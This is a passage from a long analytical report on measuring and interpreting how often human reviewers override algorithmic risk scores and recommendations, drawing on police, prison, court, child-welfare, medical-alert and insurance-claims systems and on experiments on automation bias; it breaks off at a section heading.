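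The Star also reports a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. Of these women, 55 had scores of negligible or low risk, and an upward override might have brought them more protection. But in an override count, an officer who accepts a dangerously low score looks the same as one who accepts a correct score.

Catalonia's prisons have used another tool, RisCanvi, since 2009 to inform decisions about parole, leave and prison conditions. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, describe it as a logistic regression that estimates a probability from 43 features of the inmate and his history. Cut-off values turn the probability into a low, medium or high risk.

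AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that about 750 people worked with RisCanvi every day, roughly eleven years after its introduction. About 100 of them were "validators", who checked whether the information colleagues had entered matched the risk level. Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, told AlgorithmWatch that the algorithm's result matched the validators' decision "in 95% of cases, if not more". He gave no count or period, so the figure is an official's estimate, not a published statistic.

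It is also unclear what Camps meant by a case. RisCanvi estimates five separate risks: self-harm, violence inside prison, breaking the terms of a sentence or leave, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. A validator who changes only one of the five levels has still changed the inmate's assessment. If validators changed 5 percent of all levels, they could therefore have changed as many as 25 percent of assessments.

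Agreement is also more likely when most people get similar results. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of RisCanvi published by the Catalan justice department, found that the full assessment gave a high risk of general reoffending to about 6 percent of the people who did not reoffend and about 19 percent of those who did. Whatever the mix of the two groups, at least 81 percent of people were not rated high, so a validator who never looked at the output and never chose "high" would match the algorithm on that question at least that often. An auditor can detect such agreement by calculating the override rate separately for people the algorithm rated low, medium and high.

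### Higher rates in child protection and courts

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare hotline workers see an algorithm's risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report about a child. A study by De-Arteaga and co-authors, summarised in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was a wrong estimate of risk, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval.

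This is better evidence of checking than any overall override rate, because it compares how the same kind of worker responds to correct and incorrect scores. Someone who accepts everything, or who overrides at random, would treat the two alike. On Woods's distinction, the difference between the two rates reflects the workers' ability to recognise a bad score, while the overall rate also depends on how much evidence they want before they object.

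Lee and colleagues also cite work by Cheng and co-authors on the gap between Black and white children in Allegheny's decisions to investigate. The gap would have been 20 percent if the county had followed the algorithm alone, but the workers' decisions reduced it to 9 percent. They could hardly have done so without departing from the tool fairly often. Lee and colleagues don't give the number of overrides in either study, so there is no Allegheny rate to compare with Spain's.

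Judges in the United States depart from risk scores openly and often. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores people awaiting trial on nine factors and recommends conditions for their release. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the first randomised field trial of such a tool, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges followed the PSA's recommendation in 70 percent of the cases in which they received it, so they departed from it in about 30 percent of those cases, not of all 1,891.

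The trial found that giving judges the PSA did not significantly change how often they wrongly judged that someone would, or would not, reoffend. The result held across gender and race.

The trial can also help separate agreement from influence, because some judges decided without the PSA. A judge may follow a recommendation only because she would have made the same decision anyway. According to Lee and colleagues, the trial found that the PSA had little overall impact on judges' decisions. If so, judges who never saw the recommendation must have made the decision it called for nearly as often, and most of the 70 percent was probably agreement that would have happened without the software. Some of the 95 percent for VioGén and RisCanvi is surely agreement of this kind too, but nobody can say how much because they have no such comparison group.

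Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance by judges. They point to high override rates in several studies and to research on sentencing in Virginia, where the influence of the recommendations fell over time. An override rate measured in a system's first year may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in later years. They acknowledge that their conclusion is limited because the good studies cover only a few tools, almost all in the United States.

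Averages also hide differences between judges. In a study of 62 judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. Overrides can also differ between groups of defendants. In Kentucky, according to research summarised by Lee and colleagues, judges departed from a recommended default to impose harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. An auditor should therefore break the count down by reviewer and by the group affected, as well as by the direction of the override.

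Systems that give a score without recommending a decision have no override rate. Lee and colleagues studied one at a selective American university, where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. For 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which of two similarly accurate models supplied the score. The models gave different scores to more than 70 percent of applicants, yet showing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. An insurer could run a similar test on closed files by randomly showing each adjuster one of two defensible ranges and asking for a valuation. If the valuations vary with the range shown, the software is influencing them. The insurer can test this without knowing the claims' true worth.

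### Why clinicians dismiss alerts that police might have kept

Hospital medication alerts have some of the highest override rates of any rule-based system. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another or that the patient may be allergic to, the software interrupts the order with a warning. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of such alerts. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues counted 82,889 overrides among 157,483 alerts, or 52.6 percent.

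Override rates for alerts differ from VioGén's partly because the denominators differ. Suppose a doctor writes 1,000 prescriptions, the software flags 60, and she dismisses 40 of the warnings. She has overridden 67 percent of the alerts, but only 4 percent of the software's judgements if the 940 prescriptions it didn't flag count as approved. VioGén returns a risk level for every woman assessed, so its denominator includes all the easy cases, most of which an alert system leaves out.

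The order of events also matters, because the doctor has already chosen a drug when the alert appears and so has an answer of her own to defend. She can often dismiss the warning with one click and carry on with her plan, while obeying it means finding another drug or dose. If most of the day's warnings have been irrelevant, she has good reason to expect the next one will be too.

When an answer is pre-filled, accepting it takes the least effort. The police officer sees a level before he has to choose one himself, and it stands unless he changes it. To do that, he has to form a different view and, according to Martínez Cristóbal, write a report defending it. An adjuster likewise sees a range for the claim before she has to put a value on the pain herself.

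The same inattention can therefore produce a very high override rate in a hospital, where a doctor can dismiss a warning unread, and a very low one in a police station, where an officer can accept a risk level unread. This explanation is plausible, but the published rates don't prove it, because hospitals and police stations also differ in staff, workload and the accuracy of their software. A fairer test would give two groups of reviewers the same recommendation, pre-filling it for one group and showing it to the other only after they had entered their own answers.

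### The published figures and the gap in claims software

The table lists the rates. "Statistical" means that developers used data on past outcomes to choose or weight the factors, while "rule-based" means that people wrote the rules or points directly. The two categories aren't perfectly distinct. López Ossorio calls VioGén's formula a "simple algorithm", and an officer filling in its form might not notice that it differs from a rule-based questionnaire.

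| System | Type | Period or source date | Override rate | Numerator and denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job-centre profiling | Rule-based | 2014–2019 | Under 1% at first, under 4% in a later account | Percentages only |
| VioGén, Spanish police | Statistical | 2014 study; officials' statement in 2024 | About 5% | Percentages only |
| RisCanvi, Catalan prisons | Statistical | Official's statement, about 2020 | 5% or less | Percentage only |
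| Ontario offender scale | Statistical | 2021 study | 15.4%, nearly all upward | About 6,240 of 40,539 people |
| PSA, US judges | Statistical | Trial discussed in 2026 review | About 30% | Share of the cases with a recommendation, in a trial of 1,891 |
| Allegheny child-welfare hotline | Statistical | Studies discussed in 2026 | No overall rate; higher when the score was wrong | No counts |
| Medication alerts, outpatients | Rule-based | 2014 study | 52.6% | 82,889 of 157,483 alerts |
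| Medication alerts, earlier studies | Rule-based | 2006 review | 49–96% | Varies by study |
| Colossus and similar claims software | Rule-based | None | No published rate found | None |

Most of the systems with a known override rate are statistical, and most predict something that may happen later, such as a new offence. Claims software values an injury that has already happened. Adjusters might defer more to that value because no later event will prove it wrong, or less because a claimant's lawyer will dispute it. The low rates from Poland and Spain show that staff can leave nearly all of a system's results unchanged, but those rates are no basis for estimating how often adjusters override.

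No one appears to have published an override rate for injury-claims software. The evidence that adjusters rarely override it consists of testimony from former insiders such as Romano, documents that came out in litigation, and claims by consumer advocates and a competing vendor, ISO. ISO gave percentages only for insurers' savings, not for how often adjusters overrode the software.

Insurers could count overrides better, because their closed-file studies already list Colossus's recommendation alongside the payment for each claim. A regulator or a claimant's lawyer could ask for those figures, along with the claims the insurer removed from the study and every saved version of each consultation.

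## When accepting the recommendation is the right choice

Even a complete count of overrides would not show whether overriding improved decisions. An adjuster who accepts every recommendation is as accurate as the software, while one who overrides some may be more or less accurate, depending on which ones she rejects.

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, showed with a short probability calculation how easily she can do worse. In their example, a decision aid, which could be an expert system, gives correct advice 70 percent of the time. A user working alone gets 60 percent of cases right. She knows that the aid makes mistakes, so she considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, but she cannot tell good advice from bad. Considering and rejecting advice uses up time, and she gets only 40 percent of the rejected cases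 right. The joint accuracy is:

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55

She would have scored 0.70 by accepting everything and 0.60 by ignoring the aid.

Now suppose she has some ability to judge the advice, and accepts 70 percent of the correct advice but only 30 percent of the wrong advice. In 100 cases, she accepts 49 of the 70 correct recommendations. She rejects the other 21, along with 21 of the 30 wrong ones, and solves 40 percent of those 42 cases, or about 17. Her total is about 66, which is less than the 70 she would get by always accepting. With these numbers, she would have to accept about 78 percent of the correct advice and reject about 78 percent of the wrong advice to match the aid.

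Lehner and colleagues argued that, without strong evidence, nobody should assume people accept good advice more often than bad, because that would mean the weaker problem-solver could spot the stronger one's mistakes before working on the problem herself. Their argument is too strong for a claims office, where an adjuster can read a neurologist's letter that the software has no field for. The Allegheny hotline workers also had some ability to spot mistakes, since they followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, but the score of 66 shows that some ability may not be enough.

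A user can also be more accurate than the aid by judging which cases she can solve herself. Suppose she predicts, before looking at the advice, whether she will get a case right, and her prediction is correct 70 percent of the time. She solves the cases she expects to get right and accepts the aid's answer on the rest. Lehner and colleagues put her accuracy at 74.2 percent, assuming that the choice takes no time and that her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. An adjuster might work this way by valuing whiplash herself and using the software's range for injuries she rarely sees. In claims work, though, the mistakes may well be related, because experienced adjusters supply the figures for the software's initial tuning. If the adjuster and the software undervalue the same injuries, choosing between their values won't correct the error.

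### The condition for useful overrides

Many recommendations are yes-or-no, such as whether to pay a claim or grant a benefit. An override then either corrects a wrong recommendation or spoils a right one. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out the arithmetic for such decisions, which reduces to one line:

correct decisions = correct recommendations + errors corrected − right answers spoiled

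Review therefore improves accuracy only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. If there are only two possible answers, more than half of their overrides must be right. A reviewer choosing among more than two can also replace one wrong answer with another, which doesn't change accuracy.

The condition is harder to meet when the system is accurate. If the system is right 70 percent of the time, a reviewer must be more than 2.3 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If it is right 95 percent of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely, because there are 19 right recommendations for every wrong one.

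Suppose software recommends paying or denying each of 1,000 claims, and 950 of its recommendations are right. Reviewer A overrides 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations and 19 of the 950 right ones. Reviewer B also overrides 39 recommendations but picks them at random, so she can expect to override about 2 wrong ones and 37 right ones.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
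|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Reviewer A | 3.9% | 20 | 19 | 95.1% |
| Reviewer B | 3.9% | About 2 | About 37 | About 91.5% |

An override rate of 3.9 percent can result in any accuracy from 91.1 percent, if all 39 overrides replace right answers with wrong ones, to 98.9 percent, if all 39 correct errors. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, a 2024 paper, distinguishes the loss caused by following advice too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. Reviewer B overrides a reasonable number of claims, given that 50 recommendations are incorrect, but she chooses the wrong claims to override.

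An auditor who knows roughly how often the software is wrong can tell from the override rate alone that a reviewer is lowering accuracy, but only if the rate is very high. If a reviewer overrode more than 100 of these 1,000 claims, she would certainly lower accuracy, because at most 50 of her overrides could be corrections. At lower rates, the auditor has to find out which recommendations the reviewer overrode.

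Reviewer A gets only one more claim in 1,000 right than a colleague who accepts every recommendation, which hardly seems to justify reading the files. Her review would help more if the software got worse. Suppose a faulty update cuts the software's accuracy to 80 percent, and she still catches 40 percent of its errors and wrongly changes 2 percent of its right answers. In 1,000 claims, she would correct 80 and spoil 16, for an accuracy of 86.4 percent, compared with her colleague's 80 percent. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) accordingly distinguishes appropriate reliance from merely complying with an accurate system.

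*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. It compared the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it would have done, and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did no better than random. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so counting overrides would not have shown which judges were better.

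### Testing with seeded errors

A seeded error gives the auditor a right answer to compare with the adjuster's decision. She might take a closed whiplash file in which the doctors clearly expect symptoms to continue, enter "resolved" as the prognosis, and send the file to an adjuster as an ordinary claim. If the file goes out among live claims, she must stop the resulting offer before it reaches a claimant. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to check that human input is meaningful.

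The test also needs unaltered files, because an adjuster who objects to everything would catch every planted error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes this a general rule for tests of people who work with AI. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct outputs. At those rates, a reviewer of the 1,000 claims would object to 22 wrong recommendations and 95 right ones. If she acted on every objection, accuracy would fall from 95 to 87.7 percent.

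However, the experts in *EduPanel* often did not change their own ratings. They revised 21 percent of their ratings where the researchers had planted an error and 17 percent where the AI was correct. An auditor should therefore record what adjusters noticed as well as what they paid.

Airports have far more experience with seeded errors than insurers do. Their screening machines insert images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer spots them. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 officers at a European airport. Officers who did better on the projected images were more likely to find real prohibited items that undercover testers tried to smuggle through. This is good evidence that seeded errors can measure a skill people use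 in their normal work.

Each officer had to see about 100 projected images before the scores distinguished reasonably well between individuals, and more once most officers were finding over 90 percent of them. If an insurer planted errors in 3 percent of its files, an adjuster would have to handle more than 3,300 claims to see 100 of them. Most insurers would do better to pool the results and estimate how many errors a whole office catches.

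Seeded errors can also make reviewers look better than they are. The officers found a larger share of the projected images than of the real items, and in earlier research about a third of such images looked unrealistic. People also tend to miss things that rarely occur, so adding errors may make reviewers more alert. The airport system also could not measure false alarms.

The choice of errors matters too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and tested AI reviewers on them. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human adjusters may not share this weakness, but a test with only wrong codes would not show whether they do. Some files should therefore have a fact missing from the software's input, such as the ringing in the driver's ears.

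### Deciding a sample again

Blind re-decision uses mistakes made on real claims. The auditor gives closed claims to experienced adjusters but hides the recommendation, the first adjuster's codes and the payment. She then checks whether their decisions are closer to the original overrides or to the recommendations those overrides replaced. With an override rate of 3.9 percent, a random sample of 200 claims would contain only about eight overrides, so she should sample overridden and accepted claims separately.

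A second opinion is not necessarily right. An insurer's "noise audit", reported in strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, found a median difference of 43 percent between the payouts that different claims adjusters set for identical claims, roughly the gap between $7,000 and $10,000. A single blind valuation could easily fall outside a good range, so the auditor needs several for each claim and should use their middle value. Even then, the adjusters may share training and blind spots.

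The auditor can also ask the original adjuster to record a decision before seeing the recommendation. If she then changes it, the change shows how she used the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first decision already agrees with the advice. The procedure may also change her behaviour, because people may stick to their first guess, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out.

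Checking a finished decision for mistakes is a weaker test than deciding the case again. At the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, staff attorneys review a random sample of draft decisions but record only errors they consider "undebatable". *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony by Congress's audit agency, GAO, reports that this method estimated accuracy at 87.5 percent for one group of cases in fiscal 2021. But over three fiscal years, the court above the Board sent back about 80 percent of the decisions veterans appealed.

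Both figures can be right, because they cover different cases and use different standards. The court often sent a decision back because the Board had explained it badly, which doesn't mean the veteran should have won. Veterans also presumably appealed the decisions they thought they had the best chance of overturning.

### Appeals and later outcomes

Appeals are useful because someone with authority reviews the case again, but people choose which cases to appeal. In 2024, patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5 percent of refusals to approve treatment in advance under Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that cover many older Americans. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, insurers reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed refusals in whole or in part, which is about 9 percent of all refusals. Even if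 every reversal corrected a mistake, nobody knows how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong.

Appeals also tend to reveal only underpayments, because claimants who receive too much have no reason to object. Injury settlements are even harder to test this way, because a claimant who settles usually gives up the right to sue.

When a system makes predictions, later events can be used instead of an appeal to check a decision, although the decision may itself affect those events. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people under US federal supervision. Officers changed the risk level for 10.6 percent of them, nearly always raising it. About half of these overrides followed policies, mostly on sex offences, and the rest were discretionary. Among people with discretionary overrides, the original levels predicted later arrests better than the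 officers' levels did. The probability that someone who was later arrested had a higher risk level than someone who wasn't was 0.67 under the original levels and 0.63 under the officers', where 0.5 is no better than chance.

The officers' levels therefore look less accurate than the tool's, but closer supervision may have prevented some of the arrests they feared. Cohen and colleagues discount this because the overall arrest rate was 15 percent under both sets of levels. That comparison can't show whether supervision prevented arrests, because it counts the same people and the same arrests twice.

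In bail cases, some outcomes are missing because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release some of the kinds of defendants that strict judges jail, which helps researchers estimate the missing outcomes. An insurer that assigns claims to adjusters in rotation could also compare adjusters fairly, because each would receive a similar mix of claims.

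### Unequal costs, uncertain sums and low tuning

Counting right and wrong overrides treats every mistake as equally serious. Suppose each of Reviewer A's 20 corrections gives a claimant $5,000 that the software would have wrongly denied, and each of her 19 mistakes costs the insurer $1,000. She has corrected $100,000 in underpayments and caused $19,000 in overpayments. If the two amounts were reversed, she would have corrected $20,000 and caused $95,000, but her accuracy would still be 95.1 percent. The auditor should therefore weigh the overrides by their consequences and report who bears them, since an insurer and a claimant may disagree about which mistakes matter most.

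A settlement also has no single right answer, so an auditor should measure how far each payment is from a well-supported value. If several independent adjusters value the driver's whiplash at about $14,000 and the software's range stops at $10,000, an override to $12,000 is still too low but halves the shortfall. An override to $20,000 makes the error larger, even though the adjuster was right that the range was too low.

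Low tuning changes the analysis more, because it makes the software wrong in the same direction for everyone. Suppose the fair top of a range was $8,000 and the insurer tuned it down to $6,400. An adjuster who added 10 percent to every offer without opening a file would bring most payments closer to their fair value. She would not need to tell good recommendations from bad, because there would be hardly any good ones for the increase to make worse.

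Testing with seeded errors would miss this problem, since the unaltered files that count as "correct" would have the same low values. Blind re-decision could miss it too if the adjusters had learned from the software what injuries are worth. To detect it, the auditor has to compare the ranges with values from outside the current system, such as independent valuations, jury verdicts or settlements from before the re-tuning. If the ranges prove too low, the insurer should raise the value of a point instead of relying on adjusters to correct every claim.

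## What experiments show about accepting wrong advice

Laboratory researchers plant errors too. They can also compare people who see the software's advice with people who don't, as the bail trial of the Public Safety Assessment did. This comparison shows how many of the wrong decisions people would have made without the advice.

### A simulated flight with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes the best-known comparison of this kind, and Skitka's report to NASA gives the details. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. Their main job was to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and respond when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these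 events and recommended a response. The researchers had told these students that only the gauges and map were always accurate.

The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events in the trials. On six of these, it gave no message. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six (41 percent), compared with 0.18 (3 percent) for students without it. On the other six, the aid recommended a response that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed the wrong recommendation 3.92 times on average (65 percent). Only one student never followed it, and 23 percent followed it every time.

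The omission result is the stronger of the two because both groups faced the same six events. The 65 percent rate of following wrong advice has no such baseline, since the unaided students had no aid to follow. Ordinary error is unlikely to explain that rate, though, because the unaided students missed few events using the same gauges.

Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events and students without it to about 84, because the aid helped more on the 88 events it got right than it hurt on the 12 it got wrong. According to the published abstract, students without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events on which the aid gave no message but not of all 100 together.

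The students guessed that the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when it was actually right about 94 percent of the time. But those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility for monitoring followed more of its wrong recommendations (a correlation of 0.66). Students who thought the aid gave more wrong recommendations followed fewer of them, perhaps because they had caught more of them.

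Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Beforehand, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, yet on a questionnaire afterwards they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. An insurer that asks its adjusters how they check the software's ranges could likewise get sincere but unreliable answers.

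In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka's group tested whether a second person would help. Pairs did no better than students working alone on either type of error, although the second student also had arithmetic problems to solve. Adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation made no significant difference either. Explaining the two types of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors.

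### Effort and source cues

The Dutch researcher Jaap Dijkstra tried to explain why users accept incorrect advice from expert systems. He used the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a general theory of persuasion developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. "Elaboration" means effortful thought about a message. Commerford and Holman (2022) explain in *Evidence specificity and auditors heuristic responses to human and non human specialists* that elaboration varies along a continuum from low to high, and that people at the low end form their judgements with simple rules.

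An adjuster who thinks carefully about the advice asks whether the doctor's prognosis supports the severity score behind the recommended range. If she gives it little thought, she relies on a cue such as its source. She assumes that a program used on thousands of claims must value whiplash injuries correctly, so she accepts the range.

The same theory can explain why people reject advice without thinking. A doctor who dismisses a drug warning because most warnings are irrelevant is also judging the source instead of the content. Commerford and Holman cite research in which auditors often ignored specialists' work.

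*Persuasiveness of expert systems* (Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, 1998) tested how the stated source of advice affected the opinions of 84 people. Participants thought expert systems were more objective and rational than human advisers when both gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the researchers attributed the advice to an expert system and set it out as if-then rules. A rule such as "if the injury is moderate and symptoms continue, then the score is 40" looks like a calculation, even though someone had to choose the 40. But these results concern opinions, and someone who considers a source objective may still reject its conclusion.

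In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999), 36 of 71 participants agreed with the expert system's incorrect advice every time. They reported less mental effort, scored lower on recall questions and rated the cases as easier than the other 35 did. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had simply trusted the system.

The recall scores are the best evidence for this because they don't depend on participants describing their own effort accurately. However, they don't establish the direction of cause. Participants were grouped by how they answered, and those who disagreed may have remembered more because a disagreement is memorable. The figure of 36 out of 71 also doesn't show how many people would have reached the same wrong answers unaided. The experiment does link constant agreement to shallow reading, so it comes closer than most to testing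 deference as well as error.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when making a correction took extra effort. Finding a mistake takes separate effort, and an adjuster who exceeds a recommended range usually has to do both.

According to Aviation Today, Skitka and her co-authors also argued that people try less hard when they share a task, even with a computer, and that they may treat the computer as an authority. The correlation between off-loading responsibility and following wrong recommendations fits the shared-task explanation but doesn't rule out the others. All of them could operate at once in a claims office where management has approved the software's range.

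### How often wrong advice reverses a correct decision

Medicine has produced the largest body of evidence from working professionals. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, found 74 relevant studies, mostly from healthcare and aviation, and pooled four healthcare experiments that had a comparison group. Clinicians who saw erroneous computer output made the corresponding mistake in 231 of 427 cases (54 percent), compared with 172 of 407 (42 percent) for clinicians who didn't see it. Across the four experiments, Goddard estimated that wrong output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent, with a confidence interval from 11 to 44 percent.

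Most of the first group's mistakes would therefore probably have happened anyway. Three of the four experiments involved reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in computer-generated drug orders, which are not quite advice.

Other researchers recorded each decision before and after the advice, which shows the effect more directly. In four such studies that Goddard reviewed, clinicians changed correct answers to wrong ones in 6 to 11 percent of cases.

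Goddard then ran her own experiment with 26 British general practitioners. Each worked through 20 prescribing scenarios, and the simulated software gave correct advice in 70 percent of them. The doctors' accuracy rose from 50.4 percent before the advice to 58.3 percent after it.

More recent software has not always produced a net gain in accuracy. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and could then see an AI system's advice. The researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of a 25 percent threshold. In 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correcting 29 errors and introducing 38.

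| Experiment | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers reversed | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman, 1999, diagnosis | 12% | 6% | +6 points |
| Westbrook, 2005, clinical questions | 28% | 7% | +21 points |
| Goddard, prescribing | 13.1% | 5.2% | +8 points |
| *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology | 5.2% | 6.8% | −1.6 points |

All these percentages are shares of all cases, including those in which the advice was right or the clinician was already wrong. Wrong advice could not have reversed a correct answer in those cases, so the percentages understate how susceptible people were to it. In Goddard's experiment, the advice was wrong in 156 of the 520 cases. If the doctors' first answers were right in about half of those, as they were overall, wrong advice could have reversed about 79 correct answers. It reversed about 27, which is roughly one in three of those answers but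 only one in twenty of all cases.

When the software's advice was correct, the doctors' first answers were wrong in about 180 cases, and they fixed 68 of them, or 38 percent. They were only slightly more likely to accept advice that would correct a mistake than advice that would create one. They improved overall mainly because the software was right more often than wrong. These are estimates from a small group, but they show why an auditor should ask how often reviewers had the correct answer before they saw wrong advice.

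A mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, produced a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 45 percent among the most experienced. The higher figures come from mammograms with correct suggestions, which may have helped the radiologists and so account for part of the gap. Wrong suggestions were also far more common than a hospital would presumably tolerate.

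Other recent experiments found smaller losses. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, correct AI feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were unaided. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians also showed automation bias when they used a large language model for diagnosis.

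Evidence from ordinary practice is rarer. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of ECGs that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary drug treatment. Clinicians rejected the label in the other three quarters.

### The Dutch experiments that found no automation bias

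*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) found no automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined sitting on a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. A table showed a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting the teacher's future performance. The researchers told half the participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and the other half that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores had proved 95 percent accurate.

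The researchers made sure the two sources always conflicted, so participants had to decide which to believe. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, and sometimes had the best.

In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, 11.5 percent dismissed the teacher with the algorithm's lowest score, and 11.9 percent the teacher with the consultants' lowest score. Around 80 percent in each group dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. In a second experiment with 904 people, 10.8 percent dismissed the teacher the algorithm scored lowest and 9.5 percent the teacher the consultants scored lowest. Even with the two samples combined, the difference between algorithm and consultants was not statistically significant.

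The second experiment also tested whether people follow advice selectively when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher a common Moroccan surname instead of a Dutch one. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 percent dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.6 percent dismissed the one with the Dutch name.

This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. The difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers justified by having predicted its direction. It was mostly due to the participants who thought that consultants had produced the score. Among them, dismissals rose from 6.2 to 12.9 percent with the Moroccan name, while among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, they rose from 10.6 to 11.6 percent. The experiment could not establish whether those two increases really differed,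 but it gives no sign that the algorithm made the bias worse.

A third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. They followed the algorithm's score less often than the consultants' (4.8 against 8.6 percent), a significant difference. The stereotype effect also reversed. Among civil servants of Dutch descent, 5.0 percent dismissed the low-scoring teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.3 percent dismissed the one with the Dutch name.

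The timing probably explains much of this. The researchers surveyed the civil servants in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and officials had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. A third of the participants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the figures for the algorithm and the consultants were closer, at 6.9 and 8.8 percent, and the difference was no longer significant. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination, but acknowledge that participants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced in a survey run by a government-linked panel.

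*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the public were also reluctant to follow AI advice. In an identification task, 1,592 people followed incorrect advice in 9 percent of trials. They refused correct advice more often than that.

### Why the results differ

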